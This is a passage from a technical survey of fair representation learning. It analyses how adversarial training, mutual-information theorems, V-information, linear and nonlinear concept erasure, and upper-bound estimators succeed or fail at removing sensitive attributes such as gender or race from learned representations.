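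T's output indicated that adversarial training alone had separated pose from appearance, but T′ still detected a strong dependence between them. This comparison isolates the cause better than the Twitter experiment does, because both classifiers had the same capacity and had to follow the same changing encoder, so neither limitation explains why only T failed. The encoder had learned to produce codes that T's particular weights misclassified, an effect Esser and colleagues call "overpowering".

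The generated images support T′. On Market-1501, a dataset of photographs of people, the researchers used a separate model to check whether the generated person could be matched to the intended one. With adversarial training alone, the matching score was 34.8% when both codes came from the same person and 6.6% when the pose code came from someone else, so the decoder had evidently been using appearance information in the pose code. With the full method, the scores were 30.2% and 25.4%.

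When classifier T′ detects more dependence than classifier T, the full method strengthens a penalty on all the information in the pose code. The method never trains the encoder directly against T′, because the encoder could then learn to evade detection by T′ too.

### A theorem about one-to-one layers

Cerrato and colleagues argue that a large class of encoders cannot remove information at all. They consider a deterministic network in which each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix A, adds a vector b and applies a one-to-one function such as tanh or the sigmoid. Their theorem is that

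I(Z;S) = I(X;S)

for the output Z of every layer. The proof takes four steps:

1. If every layer is one-to-one, X and Z determine each other, so H(Z) = H(X).
2. The pairs (Z, S) and (X, S) also determine each other, so H(Z,S) = H(X,S).
3. Subtracting H(S) from both sides gives H(Z|S) = H(X|S).
4. Subtracting this from the equality in step 1 gives I(Z;S) = I(X;S).

The premise of step 1 is weak because a one-to-one activation function does not make the layer one-to-one. The weight matrix can merge inputs before the function acts on them. For example, a layer that computes tanh(x₁ + 2x₂) gives the same output for (2, 0) and (0, 1). Any matrix with fewer outputs than inputs maps whole lines of points to a single output, and most encoders reduce the number of dimensions somewhere.

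Cerrato and colleagues nevertheless state that different inputs always receive different outputs, even in a smaller space. This is almost true for a finite list of records. A layer gives two different records the same output only if its weights satisfy an exact equation. Adult's 45,222 records form about a billion pairs, but the weights that satisfy at least one of these equations still occupy zero volume, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution give every distinct record a different output with probability 1. *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* (2019) notes that this holds "even if T consists of a single neuron", where T is the layer's output. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) extends the argument to transformer language models, whose internal vectors for any finite set of prompts almost surely differ.

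Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) had already concluded in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* that, on a finite dataset, a hidden layer keeps all the information about the label Y that the input contained. Cerrato and colleagues' theorem states the same result for the sensitive attribute S.

A result that holds for almost all weights may still not hold for the weights the owner wants. Suppose X consists of a binary S and an unrelated coin toss A, and the encoder outputs A + w·S. Removing S without altering A requires w to be exactly zero, which is one of the exceptional cases. Gradient descent may bring w down to 0.001, but the four possible outputs (0, 0.001, 1 and 1.001) are still distinct and reveal S completely.

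### Information in the sample and in the population

If a dataset contains 10,000 distinct records and Z is different for each, then Z identifies the record and therefore the group, so I(Z;S) calculated on that dataset equals H(S), the largest possible value. This would hold even if someone had assigned the groups by tossing coins. The mutual information in the sample would then be 1 bit, but in the population it would be zero, and nobody could use Z to guess a new person's group.

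*Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) discusses the same effect for the information a layer keeps about X. The entropy of X on a dataset is the logarithm of the number of records, and in an earlier experiment the layer's information about X stayed at that value throughout training.

A data owner cares whether the theorem holds in the population. It does for almost all weights if X can take only finitely many values, as in a census form with only categorical answers, but it can fail badly if X is continuous.

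For example, let x₁ be normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of +1 in one group and −1 in the other. Let x₂ be standard normal and independent of the group. Together they carry about 0.49 bits about S. An encoder that outputs tanh(x₂ + 0.001·x₁) is deterministic and has a one-to-one activation function, but its output carries less than a millionth of a bit about S. In the previous example, 0.001·S could still be detected because A took only two values. Here the variation in x₂ masks the small contribution of x₁, just as added noise would.

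The proof also fails for continuous data because H(X) is infinite, so the subtraction in step 4 has no meaning. Amjad and Geiger prove that a deterministic layer then usually contains infinite information about X, but such a layer may still contain no information about S. For example, an encoder that outputs only x₂ keeps infinite information about X and none about S.

Discrete data adds a further difficulty, which Amjad and Geiger point out for the information bottleneck and Cerrato and colleagues apply to fairness. The mutual information changes only when two records merge or separate in the representation, so it is constant over large regions of the weights and its gradient is almost always zero. Even if I(Z;S) could be calculated exactly, gradient descent could not lower it.

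The adversary's loss has a useful gradient only because it also responds to distance. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) found the same confusion between information and distance in research that estimated information by sorting neurons' outputs into bins. The estimates fell during training, although the true information could not have changed. They were measuring how tightly the network clustered its inputs. With 4,096 inputs and small enough bins, the estimate rose to log 4,096, or 8.3 nats. An adversary with small weights, like coarse bins, can't distinguish points that are close together.

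### How noise and rounding escape the theorem

When an encoder adds random noise, Z is no longer determined by X and the first step of the proof fails. The mutual information then depends on how far apart the encoder places people, so bringing the groups closer together does remove information. Moderate noise does not have to ruin the main task. Goldfeld and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits with different amounts of noise in their hidden layers. The networks averaged 50 validation errors without noise, 51 with a standard deviation of 0.1, 86 with 0.2 and about 2,200 with 0.5.

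Noisy encoders also did better in Gupta and colleagues' comparison, although the methods differ in other ways too. They scored each method from 0 to 1 on how much accuracy it preserved across a range of permitted parity gaps. On Adult, the three methods with Gaussian noise scored between 0.182 and 0.307, while the three deterministic ones scored between 0.087 and 0.155.

An encoder can still make noise ineffective by enlarging the signal. Esser and colleagues modelled the pose code as Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, but without a penalty on the size of the signal, their encoder could place the codes far enough apart to preserve information about appearance. An adversary can usually detect a large, simple signal but may miss a complex one. If the encoder outputs (A, A xor S) with noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each coordinate, nearly the whole bit of information about S survives,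 yet a logistic regression can't detect it.

Releasing several noisy copies of a representation also weakens the protection. *FairNVT* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to the part of an image representation that carries the sensitive attribute. In its evaluation, averaging several independently perturbed copies made the attribute easier to recover. If a representation encodes the attribute S as 0.001·S and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 10,000 copies would permit a parity gap of 0.38, compared with 0.004 for one copy. The data owner should therefore draw the noise once per person and publish only that noisy copy.

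Rounding, or quantisation, removes information by merging different inputs. If the owner rounds 0.001·S to two decimal places, everyone gets 0.00 and the leakage is exactly zero. But if the encoder outputs 0.0045 + 0.001·S, the same rounding gives 0.00 for one group and 0.01 for the other, and the full bit still leaks. The owner therefore has to measure leakage after rounding, which is easy if Z takes few enough values to count. The owner also has to publish the rounded values. Amjad and Geiger describe methods that quantise only to calculate the training loss, which would leave the fine detail in the published Z.

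Ordinary networks have two other exceptions. The ReLU activation function replaces every negative number with zero, so it is not one-to-one. Computers also have finite precision, as Cerrato and colleagues acknowledge. In 32-bit arithmetic, the usual formula for the sigmoid returns exactly 1 for every input above about 17, so those inputs can't be told apart from the output.

### Eight methods under automated attack

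Cerrato and colleagues tested how much of this matters in practice by training eight methods on six datasets and attacking the representations with automated machine learning, which tries many kinds of classifier and tunes each one. The datasets were Adult, COMPAS (which records whether people who had been arrested committed another crime), German credit, a bank's marketing data, and census data from Alaska and Hawaii. They chose those two states because automated machine learning predicted race there much better than linear models did, which suggested that race would be hard to remove.

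For each method and dataset, they made 15 random splits into training and test data and tried 100 settings of the method on each. They then retrained the best setting with 11 penalty weights γ between 0 and 1, where the training loss was

(1 − γ) · L_task + γ · L_fair

L_fair is the method's own fairness penalty. The attackers learned to predict S from the network's second-to-last layer and were tested on held-out people. The experiment took about 225,000 model fits and 110,000 fits by the automated attackers.

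| Method | How it limits information about S | Noise or quantisation | Attack at strong penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| BinaryMI | Penalty on calculated mutual information | Both | Near chance |
| DetBinaryMI | The same, without random sampling | Quantisation | Near chance |
| VFAE | Kernel distance between groups | Noise | Near chance |
| ICVAE | Penalty based on mutual information | Noise | Near chance |
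| DebiasClassifier | Adversary with gradient reversal | Neither | Often well above chance |
| Deep Domain Confusion | Kernel distance between groups | Neither | Often well above chance |
| NVP | Sets one variable of an invertible network to zero | Neither | Often well above chance |
| LFR | Zemel and colleagues' prototypes | Neither | Often well above chance |

BinaryMI comes from *Invariant Representations with Stochastically Quantized Neural Networks* (2022), which uses neurons simple enough that their mutual information with S can be computed. The original LFR is random, but the software library that Cerrato and colleagues used returned the same continuous output every time.

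Attackers stayed well above chance against the deterministic methods at many or all penalty weights. This is surprising at γ = 1, because the task loss disappears there and an encoder could satisfy the objective by mapping every input to the same point.

The experiment can't confirm Cerrato and colleagues' theorem, although they say it does, because the theorem concerns mutual information, which could stay constant even if every attacker scored at chance. They also tested a ReLU version of the adversarial method, to which the theorem does not apply, and it also failed to remove the information consistently. One-to-one layers therefore can't be the only cause. Tuning may be another, since the researchers chose each method's settings for task performance with the fairness penalty switched off. Tuning the adversary to detect S might have left less information about S in the representation.

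DetBinaryMI got close to chance without any randomness, so quantisation can be enough. VFAE and Deep Domain Confusion both penalise a kernel distance between the groups, but only VFAE, which adds noise, got close to chance. The two also have different architectures, so noise may not explain the whole difference.

The researchers recommend testing on data whose distribution is known, and made a first attempt with particle physics. The network had to identify a rare decay without its output depending on whether an event came from a simulation or a real detector. As the penalty increased, BinaryMI's outputs for the two sources became more alike, while the adversarial method's became less alike.

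### Fair decisions from leaky representations

Many of the leaky encoders still led to fair decisions. On COMPAS, the adversarial method had the best accuracy-parity trade-off of the eight methods, although attackers could recover ethnicity from its representation.

Cerrato and colleagues attribute this to a weak decision-making classifier. When S and Y are correlated, an inaccurate classifier also has a small parity gap. Suppose that 70% of one group and 30% of the other repay their loans. A lender who predicts repayment perfectly has a parity gap of 0.4. A lender whose predictions are right 60% of the time, for both repayers and defaulters in each group, approves 54% of one group and 46% of the other, for a gap of 0.08. The gap is smaller because the lender makes more errors, so it is not evidence that Z hides the group.

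The scaling example suggests another explanation. A task classifier trained alongside the encoder often has small weights too, so it can't use 0.001·S any more than the adversary can. Its decisions will then be fair, but unfairness can appear when someone trains a new classifier on rescaled data, as Gupta and colleagues did.

In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) found the same combination. They tested methods on five tabular datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, and two chest X-ray tasks, after removing half of the positive cases from one group to widen the difference in base rates. They then trained new classifiers to recover the sensitive attribute from the representations and scored them by AUROC. This is the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance.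 Every method made the attribute harder to recover, but none made the representation fully independent of it.

On the tabular data, the strongest setting of the best method lowered the AUROC from 0.63–0.93 to 0.52–0.58. On the X-rays, it fell from 0.98 to 0.62 for one disease and 0.64 for the other, while the diagnoses had a parity gap of only 0.01. Those AUROCs imply that other decision rules based on Z could have much larger gaps. If no decision rule based on Z has a parity gap above D, no classifier's AUROC can exceed 1 − (1 − D)²/2. An AUROC of 0.62 therefore means that some decision rule based on Z has a gap of at least 0.13, and an AUROC of 0.64 means a gap of at least 0.15.

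## Information that a limited observer can use

Some leaky representations, such as those in the chest X-ray tests, still led to fair decisions. An owner might conclude that information does no harm if nobody can extract it, so the right target is the information that realistic users can extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) defined this quantity exactly in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They call it V-information, where V is the family of predictors available to the user.

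### Definition

A predictor f in V receives either a representation z or no input at all, written ∅, and returns a probability for each group. V-information is the improvement in the family's best log-loss when it receives Z:

H_V(S|∅) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[∅](S)]

H_V(S|Z) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[Z](S)]

I_V(Z→S) = H_V(S|∅) − H_V(S|Z)

Here inf is the lowest value that members of V can reach or approach. The direction of the arrow matters because a family may predict S easily from Z but be unable to predict Z from S.

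V must also satisfy a condition called optional ignorance. If any predictor in V returns a distribution P for some input, V must contain a predictor that returns P for every input, and also when it receives no input. A neural network satisfies this if its last layer can have zero weights and any biases.

Without optional ignorance, V-information can be too low or too high. Suppose a coin toss sets Z to +1 or −1, independently of which of two equal-sized groups a person belongs to, and every predictor that receives Z must give it a weight of at least 1. The best log-loss is 1 bit without Z and 1.17 bits with it, so the V-information is −0.17 bits. Suppose instead that predictors without Z must forecast a 90% probability for one group, while predictors with Z may forecast 50%. The V-information is then 0.74 bits, even though Z is still unrelated to group.

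With optional ignorance, V-information is never negative, and it is zero whenever Z and S are independent. It can also be zero when they are dependent, if no predictor in V can detect the dependence. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information.

### What a fully trained adversary minimises

A network that ends in a softmax layer with free biases can predict the true group shares without using Z, so H_V(S|∅) = H(S). V-information then equals the surrogate for the best adversary in V, which is H(S) minus the lowest log-loss in the family. Adversarial training therefore minimises V-information exactly if the adversary is fully optimised before every encoder update.

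Xu and colleagues apply this argument to four earlier methods. However, the argument requires an adversary with log-loss, which neither VFAE nor Madras and colleagues' preferred method uses.

For an adversary r that belongs to V but may not be its best member, the gap between mutual information and the surrogate splits into two parts:

gap = [I(Z;S) − I_V(Z→S)] + [L(r) − H_V(S|Z)]

The first bracket is the information that no predictor in V can extract. The second is how far the trained adversary falls short of the best predictor in V. If an owner adopts V-information as the target, the first bracket no longer counts as an error, but the second still does.

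The recorded failures fall in different brackets. When a logistic regression is applied to the xor encoder's output, the whole missing bit is in the first bracket. In the Twitter experiment, where the adversary and the attacker had the same architecture, the leakage that the attacker found is in the second bracket, so V-information also includes it.

### The case for this target, and its guarantee

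Encryption gives the clearest argument for V-information. With unlimited computation, anyone could convert between a message and its ciphertext under RSA, a public-key encryption scheme, so both have the same mutual information with any label. In practice, the ciphertext is useless to anyone without the private key. An owner who insisted on low mutual information would have to reject such a representation, even though no lender without the key could use it to discriminate.

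Mutual information is also hard to minimise with a deterministic encoder, because in a finite sample it almost always stays at its maximum. V-information can still fall, because a limited predictor may be unable to tell the groups apart.

Finally, V-information comes with a finite-sample guarantee. Let Î_V be the V-information calculated on n records, using the predictors in V that fit those records best. Suppose all log-probabilities lie between −B and B. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

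|I_V − Î_V| ≤ 4·R_n + 2B·√(2 log(1/δ)/n)

R_n is the family's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its log-probabilities can match random plus and minus signs attached to the records. It is large for a family that can memorise data, and it typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

The bound is too loose for the precision fairness requires. If forecasts stay between 1% and 99%, B is 4.6 nats. With Adult's 45,222 records and 95% confidence, the last term alone is then 0.17 bits. An owner can reduce that term to about 0.04 bits by using the fact that log-probabilities of a discrete attribute are never positive, and by treating the group shares as known. But ruling out a parity gap of 0.1 requires less than 0.007 bits, which would take more than a million records even ignoring R_n.

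The theorem also assumes that the owner calculates Î_V from the best fit in the family. Gradient descent on a neural network may not reach that fit, which would make the estimate too low. The theorem treats the distribution of Z as fixed in advance, so the owner needs records that were not used to train the encoder. The guarantee covers only the population from which those records came.

### Processing can create V-information

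Processing Z can raise its V-information about S, even though it cannot raise its mutual information with S. Xu and colleagues consider this an advantage because it explains why decryption and feature learning are useful. It is a weakness for a data owner, because users can also process Z and may make S easier to predict.

A logistic regression extracts nothing about S from the xor encoder's two columns, z₁ = A and z₂ = A xor S. If an analyst adds their product as a third column, a routine step in regression, S becomes a linear function of the columns, z₁ + z₂ − 2z₁z₂. The same kind of logistic regression can then extract as close to the full bit about S as its weights allow.

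Rescaling has this effect if V limits the size of the predictors' weights, as in the earlier example of 0.001·S. This is in some tension with the guarantee, because limiting the weights is a common way to keep log-probabilities bounded.

The argument from encryption is weaker than it looks for the same reason. The xor encoder is a one-time pad, which is an unbreakable cipher if the key is secret, but it outputs the key A alongside the ciphertext. Adversarial training doesn't make an encoder keep a key secret or prevent someone with labelled examples and a better method from decoding its output.

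Simai and colleagues measured how much information a user can recover by inverting a published transformation. They edited internal vectors of the language model Qwen2.5-7B to hide whether a prompt was toxic. One of the methods, MiMiC, is an affine map that matches the means and covariances of the two classes. New classifiers identified toxic prompts with 71.3% accuracy after the edit and 84.9% after the researchers inverted the map, compared with 86.8% on the unedited vectors. Chance accuracy was 50%.

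The inversion can't have changed the mutual information. If the classifiers were the neural networks that the paper uses elsewhere, their first layer could also have represented the inversion, so the V-information of the unrestricted family did not change either. The inversion made the information easier to learn. Dimensionality reduction probably did the same for the neural attackers of Akbari and colleagues, which succeeded only after it was applied. A family that describes real users therefore has to reflect how they preprocess data and train models, as well as which functions those models can represent.

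### Attacks from another family

The owner seldom knows which family the users will have. Xu and colleagues tested what happens when the guess is wrong, using three datasets. The sensitive attribute was gender in Adult, age in German credit, and one of 18 combinations of age and gender in Heritage Health, a set of patient records. They trained representations against three families and attacked each representation with all three:

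- V_A forecasts the group by averaging the labels of training records, weighted by their distance from z.
- V_B is a two-layer neural network with ReLU activations.
- V_C is a three-layer neural network with leaky ReLU activations, which shrink negative inputs instead of replacing them with zero.

Each family usually extracted less information from representations trained against it than from those trained against another family. In one case, training against V_A had spread the groups more evenly through the space, but an attacker from V_B still reached an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.857. If the attribute in that test had two groups, some decision rule based on Z had a parity gap of at least 0.46.

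The experiment shows that protection does not carry over reliably between families. Imperfect training would give the same results as patterns that the training family could not represent, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed to the difference.

### Building the users' processing into the family

If Z hides group membership from a family of predictors V, it also hides it from every smaller family within V, provided that both families can predict the true group shares without Z. The natural fix is therefore to enlarge V until it includes every predictor that users might apply.

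Let T be the set of processing steps that users may apply. T includes doing nothing, and any two steps in a row also count as a step in T. The enlarged family V_T contains every predictor f[t(z)] with f in V and t in T. For any step t in T,

I_{V_T}(t(Z)→S) ≤ I_{V_T}(Z→S)

For any predictor in V_T that takes t(z) as input, V_T also contains the predictor on z that first applies t. The best log-loss on t(Z) therefore cannot be lower than the best log-loss on Z, so the users' permitted processing can no longer create V-information.

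As the xor encoder showed, linear decision rules can have a parity gap even when the V-information for linear predictors is zero. To rule this out, the owner can extend the predictor family further by adding, for every decision rule d that users might apply, all predictors that give one forecast to the people d approves and another to those it rejects. The best of these has a log-loss of H(S|d(Z)), so the V-information is at least I(d(Z);S). For two equal groups, a parity gap of D then requires V-information of at least 1 − h((1 + D)/2), the same lower bound as for mutual information. The owner can therefore bound the parity gap of all these decision rules without measuring I(Z;S).

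The burden depends on T, and it is small for shifting and rescaling columns because linear predictors with unlimited weights can already do both. To keep the log-probabilities bounded, the owner can restrict the forecasts instead of the weights.

If users can first apply their own neural network, V_T contains deeper networks, so the owner has to train a deeper adversary to its optimum, and the complexity term in the guarantee grows. If the users' networks can be of any size, V_T can approximate every predictor, and V-information becomes mutual information again, which is hard to estimate. If V_T is instead the family of all polynomial-time predictors, adding polynomial-time processing before a predictor gives another member of the family, and well-encrypted data still counts as private, but nobody can search the family for its best predictor.

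In practice the owner would have to set a computational limit, such as a maximum network size for preprocessing and prediction combined. This is reasonable if a contract or a known software system restricts what users do, but much harder to justify if the owner publishes the representation to strangers.

### Linear concept erasure

For one family, the owner can solve the problem exactly. Concept erasure edits an existing representation, often a language model's internal vector, so that it no longer reveals a chosen attribute. *LEACE* (2023) proves that these three conditions are equivalent:

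- Under every convex loss, including log-loss, no linear predictor of S does better than a constant.
- All groups have the same average representation.
- Every column of the representation has zero covariance with membership of every group.

Because the loss is convex, a linear predictor's average loss on a group is at least its loss at the group's average representation. So if all groups have the same average representation, the predictor does no better than a constant forecast. But if the averages differ, the gradient of the log-loss at the best constant forecast is not zero, so some linear predictor improves on it.

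LEACE makes the group averages equal without training an adversary. It transforms the data so that its features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, removes the directions in which the group averages differ (only one direction if there are two groups), and then reverses the first transformation. Of all affine edits that make the group averages equal, it changes the data least, measured by mean squared distance.

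On short biographies encoded by BERT, LEACE reduced a logistic regression's accuracy in predicting gender to chance, while accuracy in predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Rescaling the encodings doesn't undo the protection, because an affine map keeps the groups' averages equal. LEACE has no training shortfall, but the averages are exactly equal only for the records used to calculate them and will differ slightly for new people.

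A linear decision rule can still treat two groups differently when no linear predictor of group membership from Z has a lower log-loss than a constant. Suppose Z is a single number that is 0 for everyone in the first group. In the second group, it is 1 for 90% of people and −9 for the rest. Both groups average 0, so no linear predictor can beat a constant. But a lender who approves everyone with Z above 0.5 approves 90% of the second group and nobody in the first.

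*LEACE* lists statistical parity for linear classifiers as another equivalent condition, but equal group means guarantee parity only for average scores, not for decisions made with a threshold. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the related point that a linear score can still be informative under AUROC when group means are equal. In the example, the AUROC is 0.9.

Nonlinear predictors may also recover S. *LEACE* acknowledges that stacking one classifier on the output probabilities of another can be enough. It leaves open whether a network trained under a linear constraint would learn to encode S nonlinearly, as the xor encoder does.

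Such failures are not inevitable. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) presents a method that guarantees protection against the worst-case linear attacker, and reports that the method also protected well against deep neural networks. The guarantee does not cover this second result, which depends on the data and the attackers.

### Nonlinear erasure

One extension is to erase S from nonlinear features of the representation. Kernel methods make this practical because they are linear in a large set of nonlinear features determined by the kernel. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) found that this protected gender reasonably well against an attacker using the same kernel, but attackers using a different kernel or a neural network could still recover it. Changing the kernel, or even its settings, changes the features and therefore the family.

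*LEACE* conjectures that no tractable method can protect against general nonlinear attackers without destroying useful content, unless we know in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the original representation could contain S in encrypted form, and erasing S may be at least as hard as finding it. Two years later, *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still described the general task as "largely an open problem".

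The newest methods are designed to make Z and S independent instead of protecting against one family of observers. Obliviator, by Akbari and colleagues, minimises a kernel measure of dependence called HSIC. With a suitable kernel, the population value of HSIC is zero only if Z and S are independent. The method alternates between training an encoder and realigning its output so that information about the main task remains easy to read.

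On fine-tuned BERT representations of the biographies, the version of erasure that uses the profession labels took about 5,900 seconds to reduce gender prediction accuracy from 99.4% to chance. About 5,600 of those seconds were spent going from 63% to chance.

It also had a significant drawback when S and Y were correlated. In a test on tweets, Akbari and colleagues varied how unevenly the two dialects were split between happy and sad tweets. The table compares the original representation with one from which attackers could predict race with 55% accuracy.

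| Share of the larger dialect in each sentiment class | Sentiment accuracy, before and after | Parity gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4%, 74.5% | 0.108, 0.024 |
| 60% | 75.6%, 69.6% | 0.227, 0.060 |
| 70% | 74.2%, 62.8% | 0.311, 0.065 |
| 80% | 72.4%, 57.8% | 0.375, 0.067 |

They attribute the growing loss of accuracy to biased estimates of HSIC, but part of the loss would remain even with perfect estimates. In data with an 80% split, 80% of one group's tweets and 20% of the other's are happy. Zhao and Gordon's theorem implies that, under exact parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 0.6, so accuracy on such data cannot exceed 70%.

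Simai and colleagues also penalise HSIC, but they preserve information differently. They train a decoder to reconstruct the original representation from Z and the true value of S, so Z needs to keep everything except S. On BERT representations of the biographies, new classifiers predicted gender with about 56% accuracy, compared with 53.7% from always guessing the larger group. Profession accuracy was about 74%, against 61% for the better version of Obliviator at a similar level of leakage.

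Perfect reconstruction and exact independence together guarantee a property called perfect nonlinear guardedness, meaning that Z reveals nothing about S and keeps as much as possible of everything else. The theorem behind this result assumes independence, so it guarantees how much useful information survives but does not show that training has removed S.

The training penalty can also miss information about S in a column with very small values. Both methods can normalise the length of each representation to stop the encoder from lowering HSIC by shrinking its whole output. This rescales the representation as a whole, but it does not scale each column separately, which is the step that exposed gender in Adult. If one column is 0.001·S and the others are of ordinary size, normalising the length leaves that column almost as small as before.

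Simai and colleagues found some remaining dependence in further tests. On the mention-detection tweets, a neural network predicted race with 52.9% accuracy, a support vector machine with 56.0% and a nearest-neighbour classifier with 57.3%. With two equal groups, 57.3% implies a parity gap of about 0.15. They also tested for independence directly, using HSIC on 20 separate samples of held-out tweets. The test rejected independence in none of the samples of 1,000 tweets, 4 of the samples of 2,000 and 13 of the samples of 5,000.

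## Upper bounds and other estimates of mutual information

The adversary's log-loss can underestimate leakage, which rewards the encoder for hiding S. An estimate that erred on the high side would remove this incentive, because a weak network would make the leakage look larger than it is. Such estimates exist, but several others that people use in place of an adversary can also underestimate leakage, including one with "upper bound" in its name.

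### Splitting the leakage into two terms

The usual route to an upper bound starts from the information that Z carries about X and S together. The chain rule for mutual information gives two ways of adding it up:

I(Z;X) + I(Z;S|X) = I(Z;S) + I(Z;X|S)

I(Z;X|S) is the information that Z gives about a person's record to someone who already knows the person's group. I(Z;S|X) is zero if the encoder sees S only through X, since Z then depends on nothing but X and random noise. (X may include S as one of its columns.) Rearranging gives

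I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|S)

If R is an upper bound on I(Z;X) and C is a lower bound on I(Z;X|S), then R − C is an upper bound on the leakage, I(Z;S).

The xor encoder illustrates the difference from adversarial training. Let X consist of S and the coin toss A. The last column of the table gives R − C when R is exact and the network used to compute C has learned nothing, so C is zero. All values are in bits.

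| Encoder's output | I(Z;X) | I(Z;X) with the group known | Leakage | R − C with a useless network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, S) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (A, A xor S) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Replacing S with A xor S lowered the logistic adversary's estimate from about 1 bit to zero. The same change cannot bring the upper bound below the true 1 bit, however poor the network is. But a poor network also makes the harmless encoder in the last row appear to leak.

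Training is also simpler. The network behind C is trained to raise C, which lowers R − C, and the encoder is also trained to lower R − C. Their objectives align, as those of the encoder and the task classifier do, so there is no adversarial game that could cycle without converging.

The owner should calculate C on held-out records, as with an adversary's log-loss, because a network that memorises its training records can make C too high and R − C too low.

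### Reconstruction

Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, obtain C from a decoder, a network that tries to reconstruct X from Z and S. If the decoder gives the true record a probability of p(x|z,s), then

I(Z;X|S) ≥ H(X|S) + E[log p(X|Z,S)]

This is the familiar log-loss bound with X in place of S. Because the decoder receives S separately, the encoder can drop S from Z without making the reconstruction worse, and the penalty on I(Z;X) favours doing so.

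H(X|S) depends only on the data, so Moyer and colleagues leave it out of the training loss. That is fine for training, but the owner needs H(X|S) to calculate the bound, and nobody knows the entropy of a census record to within a hundredth of a bit. The owner therefore can't tell from a low training loss whether the leakage is 0.005 bits or 0.5.

For R, they use the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the encoder's output distributions for two randomly chosen records. This is an upper bound on I(Z;X), and it has a simple formula if the encoder adds Gaussian noise, but it can be very loose. For example, if there are only two records, equally common, and the encoder places them 10 standard deviations apart, the average divergence is 25 nats, although Z can carry at most 0.69 nats about which record it came from.

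On the Adult dataset, Moyer and colleagues trained new attackers to predict gender from three kinds of representation. Always guessing the larger group would be correct 67.5% of the time.

| Method | Attacker's accuracy | Income accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial method of Xie and colleagues | 88.8% | 83.1% |
| VFAE | 88.2% | 84.2% |
| Reconstruction bound | 77.6% | 84.2% |

The adversary trained with Xie and colleagues' encoder predicted gender poorly, but Moyer and colleagues' new attacker predicted it easily. They could not reproduce the low leakage that Xie and colleagues had reported, and acknowledge that they may have accidentally built a stronger attacker.

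The reconstruction method leaked much less, but an attacker accuracy of 77.6% is still far from safe. Even if all the attacker's errors fell on the smaller group, it would misclassify only 69% of that group, so using its guesses as decisions would produce a parity gap of at least 0.31. The same calculation gives a gap of at least 0.66 for the adversarial method. An upper bound on leakage protects people only if training brings the bound close to zero.

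### A loose bound combined with an adversary

Song and colleagues' *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* drops I(Z;X|S) altogether and uses R alone as an upper bound on the leakage. To calculate R, they compare the encoder's output distribution for each person with a fixed reference distribution p(z), called a prior:

R = E[D(q(z|X) ‖ p(z))] = I(Z;X) + D(q(z) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution for record x, and q(z) is its average over the population. The last divergence is never negative, so R is at least I(Z;X), which is at least I(Z;S).

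This bound exceeds the leakage by at least I(Z;X|S), which includes all the useful information Z contains about people within a group. Bringing the bound below 0.007 bits would leave Z with almost no information about anyone. Song and colleagues therefore add the adversarial term described earlier, so the complete method combines a valid bound that is too loose to be useful with a tighter estimate that can underestimate the leakage.

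On the Adult dataset, Gupta and colleagues found that Song and colleagues' method was competitive when the permitted parity gap was small, but gained little accuracy when larger gaps were allowed, because its loose bound kept penalising harmless information about X.

### Contrastive estimation

Gupta and colleagues use the same R, with a standard normal prior, and subtract a lower bound on I(Z;X|S) that needs no decoder. A network f scores how well a representation matches a record. For each person, it compares the person's own z with a set of M representations from the same group, including that z:

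C = E[ log ( e^f(z,x,s) / ((1/M) Σ_j e^f(z_j,x,s)) ) ]

C is zero if the network can't tell which representation belongs to the record, and approaches log M if it always can. The other representations come from the same group, so recognising the group does not help, and C measures only what Z reveals about people within that group. Sampling these other representations is easy when S has few values, because the training batch already contains other members of each group.

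C contains no unknown constant, so the owner can calculate R − C. Using C also avoids modelling every column of X. When Gupta and colleagues compared the two versions on Adult, the reconstruction version kept accuracy high but left large parity gaps, and the contrastive version reached smaller gaps.

They also changed the main task. Maximising I(Z;Y) conflicts with minimising I(Z;S) when S and Y are correlated, so they maximise I(Z;Y|S) instead, by giving the task classifier S during training. Z then needs to contain only the information about Y that S does not provide. This gave much better trade-offs on Adult. The method can fail when Y depends on a combination of Z and S, as in Y = A xor S. The encoder then keeps A, which predicts Y perfectly when combined with S but is no help to a classifier that has only Z.

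### The weight of 2

The loss that Gupta and colleagues actually minimise in their main experiments is not an upper bound on the leakage. They tried weights on C from 0.2 to 5, found that 2 worked best, and trained on R − 2C. If both estimates are exact, this equals

I(Z;X) − 2·I(Z;X|S) = I(Z;S) − I(Z;X|S)

A weight between 0 and 1 would have kept the bound valid as long as C is not negative, though a smaller weight makes it looser. A weight of 2 can put the result below the leakage, and even below zero.

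It can also make training prefer the leakier of two encoders. In the table, both estimates are exact and all values are in bits.

| Encoder | I(Z;X) | I(Z;X) with the group known | Leakage | Loss with weight 1 | Loss with weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Second | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |

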